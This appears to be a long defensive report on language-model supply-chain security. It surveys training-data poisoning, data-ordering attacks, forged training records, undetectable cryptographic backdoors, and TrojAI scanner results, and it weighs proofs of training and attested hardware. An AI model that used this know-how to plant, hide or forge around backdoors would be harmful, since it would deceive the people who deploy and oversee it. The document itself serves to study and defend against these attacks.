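In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They compared it with talkie and two modern models on school science questions (ARC-Easy) and on HellaSwag. They also had a language model rewrite HellaSwag questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of the 1800s.

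| Model | Weights | Latest text | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | HellaSwag in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 49.8% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 48.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 65.9% | 54.0% |

On old prose, talkie comes within two points of Qwen3-4B. Much of its disadvantage on this test therefore seems to come from unfamiliarity with modern English, but that would still be a problem for a bank whose customers write modern English. Talkie also isn't the best model for questions about the past. *Chronologic* (2026) reports that recent reasoning models score above 90% on knowledge and fill-in-the-gap questions about earlier periods, while talkie struggles with the fill-in-the-gap questions. Talkie does better at writing new passages in a period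 style.

Although the text is old, the files are modern, and later material got into both corpora. Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany, and TypewriterLM learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Luo and colleagues traced to a periodical that the library's records dated by the year the series began. An attacker who can alter those records could presumably get a new document past the date filter in the same way. But 97.7% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from a single collection of Harvard Library books, so few people could do that.

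Other steps can also reintroduce modern models. Levine and colleagues tried newer, more accurate transcription programs but found that they tend to insert modern facts. For fine-tuning, the team took questions and answers from old etiquette manuals and cookbooks, but used Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold conversations with it for further training. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing only answers made of words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of common function words. A Claude model still wrote the first thousand instructions to go with those answers, and people reviewed them.

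The bank would give up less with a later cutoff. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes similar models for Polish, lists model families with a separate cutoff for each year from 1999 to 2024, built to test financial forecasts using models with no data from the period being forecast. The bank could choose 2019, when far fewer people had a reason to influence language models. It would need a copy made at the time, such as an old Common Crawl snapshot, because a page dated 2015 may have been written last week. The data would still contain old spam and propaganda, and the model would lack information about recent years. *Wieszcz-XIX* cites research finding that a long gap between training and use hurts performance.

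### Text written by a model

A developer can also keep the public from contributing to the corpus by having a model write all of it. In small experiments, this doesn't reduce capability and may improve it. *It's All Training* (2026) compares three models with 600 million weights. One was trained on SYNTH, a corpus written entirely by models, another on English Wikipedia repeated about 17 times, and the third on educational PDF documents. The last two couldn't give valid multiple-choice answers without extra training. Even after that training, the SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice questions and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones. Neither of the other models was trained on a broad, well-filtered crawl, so the result doesn't show that generated text is better than the best web data.

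Generated text also compared well with web text in two other experiments. *BhashaKritika* (2025) reports that generated text was an effective substitute for web text in Indian languages during further training of a model with 1 billion weights. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that training on its generated text was more efficient than training on RedPajama, an open web dataset.

The bank started retraining because it couldn't check a supplier's model. If that model writes the new corpus, the bank has to trust its maker again. An ordinary backdoor might not carry over, since the supplier's model writes normal text unless a prompt contains the trigger. But a hidden preference can pass through answers that look harmless, as the *Phantom Transfer* experiments showed. The supplier's model also learned from its own training data, which usually includes web text, so strangers may have influenced it too.

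Developers don't always know which model wrote their data. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes a rule that only models with published weights could write the replies used to train the new model. Leading commercial models could help only in other ways. When the developers audited the fine-tuning data behind one version, they found text from these commercial models in two places.

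Kandpal and colleagues excluded datasets written by language models because it isn't legally settled whether someone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. The rule also keeps datasets from known generators out of the training data, but it can't exclude a chatbot's answer that somebody pasted into a forum.

### Fewer people who can insert text

Dropping a source removes its term from the sum of $p_i q_i$ that limits the buyer's risk. Anyone with a website or access to a comment box can get text into an open crawl, while TypewriterLM's corpus depends mainly on one library and the people who process its scans. The $q_i$ of the remaining sources don't change, so a poisoned forum answer is as hard to recognise in the Common Pile as in a crawl.

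The bank also knows which source each document came from. If it finds a poisoned court decision, it can ask the archive that supplied the file where the archive got it. This gives the bank less protection than a contract would, because open licences usually disclaim any warranty, and a forum's operator is not the person who wrote a given post. If the bank wants somebody to be liable, it has to pay someone to assemble the corpus and vouch for it.

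A smaller corpus gives readers fewer documents to check, but an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the corpus. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 250 poisoned documents, readers must sample about 1.2% of the corpus, or 2.8 million of the documents in Comma's filtered data. Removing the sources that anyone can write to would leave 66 million documents and shrink the sample to about 790,000. If the bank wants to keep those sources to make the model more capable, its readers should start with them.

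## Proving which data a model was trained on

A vetted corpus protects the bank only if its model was trained on that corpus. If the bank runs the training itself, it can establish which files went in by checking the vetter's hashes. If it pays a company to do the training, it gets back a file of weights, and nobody can tell by looking at that file whether the company added a few hundred documents of its own to the corpus.

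A bank that hires a trainer therefore needs a *proof of training data*, a procedure by which the trainer convinces a checker that given weights came from given data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the idea and proposed a set of tests. Ideally, the tests would accept nearly every honest trainer and reject nearly every dishonest one, even those with a lot of time and computing power. The researchers don't claim their tests meet this standard. They have not proven the tests secure, and they expected others to find new attacks.

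### What the trainer hands over

Trainers routinely save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, at regular intervals during large training runs. After the run, the trainer gives the checker the data in the order it was used, the training code and settings, and all the checkpoints. Choi and colleagues call this package a training transcript. In their main experiment, they trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens in 18,000 steps. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments.

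Repeating the whole run would cost the checker as much as the original training, so the checker repeats only a few segments. For segment $i$, it starts from the checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, trains on the data listed for that segment and gets the weights $\hat{W}_i$. It accepts the segment if these are close enough to the reported checkpoint $W_i$:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)} < \epsilon$$

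The numerator is the distance between the two results, and the denominator is how far the weights moved during the segment. The checker has to allow a tolerance $\epsilon$ because the hardware gives slightly different results on each run.

Re-running a few random segments will probably reveal cheating that continued throughout the run. But if the trainer cheated in only one of the 18 segments, re-running two at random has an 11% chance of including it, so the checker also needs tests that use little enough compute to apply to every segment.

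### How recent data shows in the weights

A network predicts text it has just trained on a little better than similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues found that this advantage is greatest at the first checkpoint after the network has seen the text and then fades. For an item $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they measure it as

$$M(d, W) = \operatorname{mean}_{d' \in D_v} L(d', W) - L(d, W)$$

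where $L$ is the prediction error and $D_v$ is a part of the dataset that the trainer kept out of training. If the transcript is honest, the items listed for segment 7 should show an unusually large rise in $M$ between checkpoints 6 and 7.

For example, the checker could draw 100 items from a segment and count how many rose by more than the median for the whole training set. If the listed items have nothing to do with that segment, about 50 should exceed the median. The probability of getting 65 or more by chance is less than 1 in 500.

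The effect also appeared in published checkpoints of three Pythia models, and it was clearer in the larger ones. Near the end of training, when the learning rate was low, it became faint in the smallest model, which has 70 million weights, but was still clear in the largest, which has 1 billion.

Sampling 1% of the data is often enough. The checker computes prediction errors on four such samples, and computing an error costs about a third as much as training on the same text, so the cost relative to the training run is

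$$4 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 1.3\%$$

Re-running segments costs extra, and two of the 18 would add another 11%.

### Fixing the order as well as the data

Each training step moves the weights in a direction that depends on the current weights and on the *batch*, the group of examples used in that step:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \nabla L(B_t, W_t)$$

Here $B_t$ is the batch, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the error on that batch grows fastest. A trainer who can see the current weights and choose the next batch can partly control how the weights change.

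The data-ordering attack that Shumailov and colleagues published in 2021 exploits this. The attacker leaves every example unchanged and looks for clean examples that together push the weights in much the same direction as a poisoned batch would. The work on architectural backdoors noted that this can plant a backdoor. Every hash matches, and even a perfect vetter would find nothing wrong with the data. A bank that specifies the data but lets the trainer choose the order is therefore still vulnerable to this attack.

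The same freedom lets a trainer forge records. Choi and colleagues built on *proof of learning*, a 2021 scheme for settling who owns a model. The owner shows the checkpoints and data, and a checker re-runs some segments of the training. The scheme only had to stop thieves who wanted to use less computing than the original training had, but other researchers soon found ways to cheat it. A thief could choose a starting point close to the stolen weights and claim it was random, or construct examples that would push the weights towards the stolen ones.

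A trainer can also hide the use of forbidden data by forging a record that lists permitted data instead. For each batch, the trainer looks for permitted examples that would have changed the weights in almost the same way, and lists those. The false record passes if the difference is within the checker's tolerance. According to Choi and colleagues, researchers demonstrated such forgeries on small networks in 2022.

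Choi and colleagues' remedy is to compute the random seed, a number that determines all the program's random choices, from the data:

$$s = H\left(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\right)$$

$H$ is a cryptographic hash, the $d$'s are the items in the dataset, and $\circ$ means concatenation. A public program turns $s$ into the starting weights and the order of the data, and the checker can recompute both. The trainer chooses only $s_{\text{rand}}$, a 32-bit number that allows several runs on the same data. Changing one character in one document gives a completely different order, so a forger can't look at the weights and then swap in a convenient example.

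The argument that this prevents forgery is partly informal. Choi and colleagues reason that trying seeds until one leads to the desired weights would take impossibly long for an ordinary large network, but they leave the full proof to others. They also note that an attacker could get around the fixed order with examples that push the weights in a chosen direction regardless of their current values, though they knew of no way to make such examples.

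### Four faked training runs

Choi and colleagues used GPT-2 to test four ways of faking a training transcript. One was to join the beginning of one run to the end of another, which hides whatever data the second run used before the join. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised the data listed before it. A forger can hide the jump by inserting invented checkpoints that move gradually from one run to the other. These kept the error curve smooth but failed the memorisation test, because they had not been trained on the listed data.

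A trainer might also skip some of the data, perhaps to save money. The memorisation test consistently distinguished complete segments from those missing 5%, 50% or 95% of their items.

Adding undeclared data is harder to catch, and the bank has most reason to fear it. The memorisation test doesn't help, because the checker can't test items it doesn't know about. In these experiments, researchers added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% program code to one segment. The weights then moved unusually far in that segment, and re-running the segment confirmed the cheating. A trainer could avoid the unusual movement by leaving out as much declared data as it adds, but it might then fail the memorisation test.

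These additions were far larger than a backdoor may need. A segment of the GPT-2 run contains about 490 million tokens, so the 5% addition was about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents that taught models to produce gibberish contained 420,000 tokens, about a sixtieth as many, and would fit into one of the run's 18,000 batches. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It also misses slight manual changes to the weights, and a trainer might be able to hide larger changes by misreporting the learning rate or combining several tricks.

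The tests can therefore give the bank good evidence that its model was trained mostly on the vetted corpus. That would be enough to settle a dispute over whether the trainer did the work, but a backdoor can come from a small amount of other training data.

### Noise, secrecy and reinforcement learning

Small additions to the training data are hard to find partly because the checker can't distinguish the tiny difference they make to the weights from hardware noise. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites work that removes this noise so that two runs produce the same weights. The checker should then be able to detect even one extra document by repeating the segment of training that included it. But the checker doesn't know which segment that is, so the bank would have to pay for the whole training run twice to be sure.

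Paying for the training twice may still be worthwhile. Xia and colleagues describe schemes in which several providers do the same computation and a referee settles any disagreement. The bank could give the vetted corpus and a fixed seed to two unrelated companies and compare the weights they return. Only one of the companies needs to be honest. However, if both use the same faulty training program, they will return the same faulty model.

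The tests also require the trainer to show its data, weights and code to the checker. Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust and releasing only hashes beforehand. How serious this objection is depends on what the bank is buying. A bank that pays for training on its own corpus already has the data and will soon own the weights, so the trainer has only its methods to protect. A developer selling a finished model may consider its corpus a trade secret and refuse to show it.

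Reinforcement learning is a more basic problem, because the seed depends on having the complete dataset before training begins, and in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own data during training. Choi and colleagues can handle data that arrives in large instalments, using a new seed for each, but they have no solution for reinforcement learning. A developer who finishes a model with reinforcement learning could therefore prove what data went into pretraining but not what went into the last stage.

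### What a zero-knowledge proof of training costs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a calculation followed stated rules without revealing its private numbers. The trainer first publishes commitments, short fingerprints that fix the data and weights while keeping them secret. The trainer then proves that each new set of weights follows from the previous one and the committed data. A proof of every step would rule out training on undeclared documents, closing the gap that Choi and colleagues left open.

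The checker can verify such a proof much faster than it could redo the calculation. A neural network's computation is mostly long sums, and a method called *sumcheck* can check the claimed total of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds, or 30 rounds for about a billion terms. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the trainer answers with a small formula that must fit the previous answer. A trainer who started with a false total will almost certainly fail one of the checks.

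Producing the proof takes the most computation, because the trainer has to account for every intermediate number. The table compares the main approaches. The approach in the last row uses protected hardware instead of a proof.

| Method | Largest model | Cost | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of each full training step | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per step | New weights follow from the old ones and the committed data |
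| Proof of each adapter training step | 13 billion weights, nearly all frozen | 122–249 seconds per step, plus 156–554 for commitments | The same, but only for the adapter |
| Proof of a finished model's score | 13 billion weights (estimate) | 131 seconds, plus commitments | How well the model does on text the checker chose |
| Attested GPUs | About 43 billion weights | 10–13% more time, or 24% with 8-bit numbers | Which program ran, and on which files if the program records them |

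The figure of 882 seconds comes from Kaizen, a 2024 system tested on an image-classification network. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the proving time for one training step, but *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists it as the time per image, with 16 images in a step. Even at 882 seconds per step, proving 18,000 steps would take about six months, and the network has less than a tenth as many weights as GPT-2.

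Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, reached 13 billion weights by proving much less. They used a common kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights frozen and trains only an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights. Verifying a step took less than 4 seconds, but producing the proof took about a thousand times as long as the training step, according to Xia and colleagues. Each step covered one example. For the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset, the proofs would take one GPU between 73 and 150 days, not counting the commitments. (The trainer could divide the work among many GPUs.)

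A faster system, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), needs 16.8 seconds per step in its fastest setting, but Xia and colleagues say it doesn't report its model size. For the bank, both systems have the same weakness. They prove that the adapter was trained on the stated data, but the billions of frozen weights underneath could still contain a backdoor.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by leaving it out of the proof. The trainer commits to a finished model, the checker then picks some text, and the trainer proves how well the committed model predicts it. Because the checker picks the text after the commitment, the trainer can't adjust the model to fit it. The 131-second figure is an estimate built from measurements of separate operations. The method doesn't show where the model came from, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, and it can find a backdoor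 only if the checker happens to include the trigger in the text.

### Attested hardware

The cheapest option is to have the chips that run the training sign a record of it. A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read or change. In a process called *attestation*, the chip signs a hash of the program it has loaded, and an outsider can check that the signature leads back to the manufacturer. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes attestations that tie a trained model to its architecture, training dataset, settings and tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens).

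Until recently, enclaves existed mainly on ordinary processors, which are too slow to train a large model. To get around this, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) leaves the heavy calculations on an unprotected GPU and has an enclave recompute a random sample of them. Like Choi and colleagues' re-runs, this sampling can miss a small change.

Newer GPUs have enclaves of their own, but reports of how much they slow training vary widely. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that each training step on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. The chips have to encrypt everything they send each other, and they were exchanging many small messages. Combining these into larger ones reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to a factor of three.

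Asad and Grunseid (2026) report the much lower figures in the table in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They trained two models on eight recent GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in low figures. They also divided the work between the GPUs differently from Lee and colleagues, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better hardware.

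Asad and Grunseid measured only a single machine. Pretraining a large model takes many machines, and they report that protected GPUs can't use the usual fast route for sending data directly between machines, so the overhead for a large run could be well above 13%. Still, a machine with eight GPUs is enough for a lot of fine-tuning, and a bank could reasonably ask a trainer for attestation of fine-tuning done on one.

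Attestation requires trusting the chip maker and the enclave's design. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection works and measured only its overhead. Lee and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the operating system and taps the connections between chips, but exclude side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. The bank is relying on the enclave to resist the trainer, who has the best access to the machine because it is usually in the trainer's own building.

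### What else the bank has to trust

Even with a perfect corpus and a proof that the trainer used it, the bank still depends on the starting weights, the training code, the compiler and the hardware.

The starting weights should be random, and a public seed lets anyone check that they are. If the trainer starts from an existing model to save money, the new model may inherit that model's backdoors, so the bank also needs to know what data the existing model was trained on. The source of the random numbers also needs checking, since tampering with it can be enough to plant a backdoor in some simple networks.

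The training code is readable, but there is a lot of it. If the checker accepts malicious code as the agreed procedure, neither a re-run nor a zero-knowledge proof will reveal it. Attestation has the same limit. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that such systems guarantee that a correctly written program did what it was told. They don't show that somebody wrote the program correctly.

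The compiler translates the code into instructions for the machine. If an attacker has altered the compiler, the instructions can differ from the code that everyone has read. The bank could compile the code with two unrelated compilers and compare short training runs from each, although rounding differences would make the comparison inexact. Hardware is even harder to inspect, and almost nobody outside the manufacturer can say what a chip does in every case.

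A bank that trains its own model can choose the code, compiler and machines and generate the seed itself. If it rents the machines, it also has to trust the cloud company, though attested hardware helps by preventing that company from altering the run. A bank that pays another company to train its model can specify the same choices in the contract, but it then needs evidence that the trainer followed them.

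The bank is probably less worried about compilers and chips than about its trainer. Compiler and chip makers serve thousands of customers and would have to plant something that recognises a training run and works on a model they have never seen. The trainer knows which model it is building and who will use it.

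## Is the origin of data easier to assure than the integrity of a model?

The bank can accept a supplier's model and examine the weights, or train its own model and examine the data. The table lists who could plant something in each case so far, what the bank can check, and how far the check goes. The last row covers the model the bank started with.

| Case | Who could plant poison | When | Available check | What the check proves | What it misses |
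|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of image addresses | Anyone who buys a lapsed domain | Between review and download | Hash of each image | The image is the one the publisher hashed | Poison that was there when the publisher hashed it |
| Wikipedia snapshot | Anyone who can edit | Just before the copy | Later edit history | No editor has reverted this text | Bad text that no editor noticed |
| Crawled web pages | Anyone who can post a comment | Before the crawler's visit | Dropping the comments | The page's comment section is gone | Poison in articles and forums |
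| Hash-pinned snapshot | The publisher | Before hashing | Signed list of hashes in a public log | Every buyer gets the same files | Whether the files are harmless |
| Fine-tuning set | Its supplier, or whoever controls the model that wrote it | While writing the examples | Readers, filters and judge models | No example looks suspicious to them | A slant spread over thousands of harmless-looking answers |
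| Corpus of known sources | Users of the public sites in it | Before collection | Record of source and licence | Which site the text came from | Why somebody wrote it |
| Outsourced training | The trainer | During training | Re-runs and memorisation tests | The trainer mostly used the listed data | A few hundred extra documents |
| Delivered model | The supplier | Any time before delivery | Signature, tests and scanners | Who supplied it, and that it has no backdoor the scanner can find | Unfamiliar or weak backdoors |

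Most of these checks confirm that a file hasn't changed or that a text came from a particular source. Only the readers and filters used on fine-tuning data and the scanners used on finished models look for harmful material, and both work best against attacks their makers expected.

### Signing a model and hashing a corpus

It is much easier to show where a model or dataset came from, and that it hasn't changed since, than to show that nobody planted anything in it. If the bank asks only about origin, the model is easier to assure than a web corpus, because the model is one file from one supplier and the corpus has millions of authors.

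A supplier proves the origin of a model with a digital signature. It computes the hash of the weights $w$ and combines it with a secret key to make the signature $\sigma$. Anyone with the matching public key $pk$ can then check that

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk, H(w), \sigma) = 1$$

A vetter can sign the list of hashes for a corpus in the same way, and the check is the same with the list in place of $w$. A valid signature proves that somebody with the secret key signed exactly these bytes, which gives the bank someone to sue. But a dishonest supplier can sign a backdoored model, and an honest vetter can sign a poisoned corpus without knowing it.

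Ordinary software has the same problem. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how, in early 2026, attackers compromised the publishing process of LiteLLM, a program for connecting to language models. The project then published a release that stole passwords and keys. A user who checked the download against a hash made by the same process would presumably have found a match.

Programmers could at least read the LiteLLM code afterwards and see what was wrong. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish files whose behaviour a person can work out by reading them, such as training scripts, from files whose behaviour nobody can work out that way, such as model weights. A dataset seems to fall in between, because people can read its documents but can't tell from reading them what a model will learn.

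Some buyers can't establish which model they are using, because it runs on the supplier's computers and they never get a file to hash. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months, while users had no older version to go back to.

Official advice mostly concerns origin too. American security agencies and their partners recommend hash checks, which can show that a file is unchanged. NIST acknowledges that cleaning a dataset works mainly when the poisoned data looks unusual. Reese and colleagues recommend careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filters on a running system and continuous monitoring. They also recommend that a dedicated team or a certification body test models before anyone uses them in critical systems. None of these measures requires evidence that a corpus is harmless, probably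 because nobody knows how to produce such evidence.

### What a corpus has in its favour

People can share the work of checking a corpus. If a hundred readers each take a different thousand documents, together they read a hundred thousand, and someone else can repeat any part of the work. Dividing up a model's weights this way is useless, because a thousand weights mean nothing in isolation.

Poisoned text also provides evidence that backdoored weights do not. Once a reader has found a planted document, people can trace it and recall it, as LAION recalled its links to abuse images. Even if the bank discovers a backdoor's trigger, it can't tell from the weights who planted the backdoor or how.

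But somebody has to recognise the first planted document, and both *Phantom Transfer* and the earlier reading estimates for web text suggest this is hard.

### What a finished model has in its favour

A test of the finished model covers everything that went into it. If the bank tries an input and gets the right answer, the corpus, training code, random numbers and chips have not spoiled the answer to that input. Checking the corpus doesn't cover the other parts of the chain, so a buyer who retrains has to check those separately, as the last section described.

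The supplier is also easier to hold responsible than the people who wrote the material in a corpus. The bank can demand a signature, insist on damages if a backdoor turns up, and refuse to buy from a company it has never heard of.

These advantages help against a hidden backdoor only if the bank can find it. Ordinary tests don't include the trigger, so finding the backdoor depends on how well scanners work.

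### Six years of building scanners

TrojAI, the American programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote, began work in 2020 to test whether backdoors in trained models can be detected. Its test team trained many models and hid backdoors in some of them. Research teams submitted detectors, which the test team ran on models the researchers had never seen. In one set of 288 street-sign classifiers, half had backdoors.

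The teams settled on two methods. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the weights, usually by comparison with models known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast but works less well on larger models. *Trigger inversion* searches for a small pattern that pushes a model towards the same output on many inputs. It takes far more computing but was probably the more successful method.

The programme's main score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The table shows the best trigger-inversion score that Reese and colleagues list for some of the rounds.

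| Task | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in pictures | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Network security | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is surprising, since they have far more possible triggers than an image classifier triggered by a sticker. One of the winning detectors, BAIT, searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete it once given the first word. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word and flags the model if a continuation has abnormally high probability. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods.

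However, BAIT only works if the backdoor has a fixed target sentence. A model backdoored to approve a fraudulent loan may only have to output "approved", which a clean model also does routinely. A backdoor that makes a model answer in German has no single target sentence.

The testers also tried the four detectors with perfect scores in the language-model round on less reliable backdoors. That round had used only backdoors that succeeded more than 95% of the time, so they used 12 models they had left out for falling short of this. The results varied a lot, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round for question-answering models the typical loss was less than 0.05. Still, a buyer can't count on an unreliable backdoor being useless to the attacker, since a fraudster who can submit twenty loan applications needs only one of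 them to go through.

Detectors also did worse outside the conditions they were built for. The testers ran detectors from three rounds of image classification on models from the other rounds, and several that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. Some teams' later detectors carried over better, but adapting them to a different kind of task, such as from images to text, still took a lot of new work.

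Then there are false alarms. Honest training can produce weaknesses that resemble backdoors, for instance when a network learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans, and they make it hard to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one. False alarms would matter more to the bank than they did in the competition, because real backdoored models are presumably rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the clean ones. The share of its alarms that are real is

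$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.1} \approx 0.009$$

or less than one in a hundred. The bank could respond by rejecting every model that raises an alarm, which costs it one clean model in ten. That may be acceptable if it has several suppliers to choose from.

The programme also tried to repair models without discarding the weights. In one comparison on street-sign classifiers, the best repair left the triggers working 7% of the time and reduced accuracy only slightly. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely.

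Despite the perfect score, their overall verdict is that large language models are an unsolved security problem for which traditional detection methods are obsolete. The score is consistent with that verdict because the language models in the competition had simple backdoors with fixed phrases, and the programme didn't reach models with more than about 7 billion weights, reasoning models or agents. It also left out methods for finding poison in a dataset, so its scores can't show whether the bank would do better by examining the data.

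### Backdoors that no scanner can find

Better scanners would help, but not against the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed. They consider a classifier $\tilde{h}$ that answers either $+1$ or $-1$, such as approve or reject. The supplier keeps a secret backdoor key $bk$ and a program called Activate, which makes a small change to any input $x$ so that the answer flips:

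$$x' = \mathrm{Activate}(x; bk), \qquad \tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from an honestly trained classifier. The strength of this claim depends on what the buyer can see. A *black-box* test can only try inputs and look at the answers, while a *white-box* test can also examine the weights and training data.

The first construction works on any classifier. The supplier adds a part that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and flips the answer if it does. Only the holder of the secret key can make such signatures, so a tester has no realistic chance of finding even one input where the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Somebody who gets hold of several doctored loan applications still can't make a new one. But the proof covers only black-box tests, and a buyer who can inspect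 the model's internals might notice the signature checker.

The second construction, which changes only the random numbers used in training, also withstands white-box tests. Even a buyer who receives the weights, the data and the random numbers can't tell that anything is wrong. The construction works for *random Fourier features*, a method in which the program draws one layer of weights at random, leaves it fixed, and trains only what comes after. The supplier draws that layer from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden structure, which the backdoor key exploits. Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for simple networks with one hidden layer.

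Each proof assumes that a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve. For random Fourier features, a program that could spot the backdoor could also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible. For the other networks, the program would have to find a small hidden group of connected points in a large random graph. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, but much of cryptography depends on assumptions of this kind.

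The white-box result covers two simple kinds of network. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a supplier could do the same with other popular training methods, so the result isn't known to apply to a large language model trained in the usual way. But it refutes the general hope that a buyer who can see everything will eventually find any backdoor.

Even if the bank can't detect a backdoor, it may still be able to prevent or disable it. The bank could supply the random numbers for training itself, or have several independent servers generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest. The public seed from the previous section serves the same purpose. These methods are easy enough to use if the supplier only provides computing power, but harder if the bank also needs the supplier's expertise to decide how to train the model.

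The bank could instead add a little random noise to each loan application before classifying it, to disturb any pattern hidden in the last digits. It would need to know how large the hidden changes can be. A supplier who expects the noise can design a backdoor that needs larger changes, and enough noise to disrupt them may make the classifier useless for honest applicants.

### Outsiders have weaker tools than suppliers

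All of these constructions require control over the weights or the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues say that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectability, because existing statistical tests detect traces of poisoning.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more formal argument for a related claim. Call the rule that decides whether an input sets off the backdoor $V$, with $V(x) = 1$ for a trigger and $0$ otherwise. The attacker collects a set $S$ of examples, labels each according to $V$, and puts them into the training data. If the attack succeeds, the trained model behaves as $V$ prescribes even on inputs that weren't in $S$, so training has learned $V$ from the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain

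$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x)$$

where $B$ checks whether the backdoor fires. This $h_S$ is a working copy of the attacker's rule. It follows that an attacker can't use poisoned labels to plant a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn, because the model couldn't have learned it either.

Kaneko tested this on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the rule was

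$$V_w(x) = \mathbb{1}\left[\langle w, x \rangle \bmod 1024 \geq 512\right]$$

where $w$ is a secret list of 16 numbers that only the attacker knows, and $\langle w, x \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. In the easy version, $w$ picks out a single position, so the backdoor fires if the number there is at least 512. In the hard version, $w$ is random, and every position matters. The table gives results for 10,000 trigger examples, where guessing would score 50%.

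| Rule | Accuracy of the planted backdoor | Accuracy of the defender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The models learned to recognise most of the training examples for the hard rule but didn't generalise to new inputs. Three published attacks with subtler triggers, such as sentence structure or writing style, followed the same pattern. The defender recovered each rule about as accurately as the attacker had planted it.

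The bank couldn't use this directly, because the defender in the proof already has labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko's result covers reconstructing the rule from such examples, but doesn't cover how to notice a backdoor. A trigger-inversion program supplied good enough examples when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, but mostly failed with ten. The proof also doesn't cover poison whose inputs an attacker has designed around a secret key. The paper appeared only in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

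Within those limits, the result favours retraining. A dishonest supplier can build cryptography directly into a model. Kaneko cites one construction that does this for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Kaneko also cites a theoretical result in which no efficient defender can recognise the trigger even when it appears. A stranger who can only add labelled examples to a corpus can't hide a rule that well. But a simple backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase may be enough, since it stays hidden if nobody thinks to try the phrase.

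### Letting many models vote

The bank can also train so that a few documents can't decide the outcome, instead of certifying every document. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into $k$ parts, train a separate classifier on each, and take the answer that most classifiers give.

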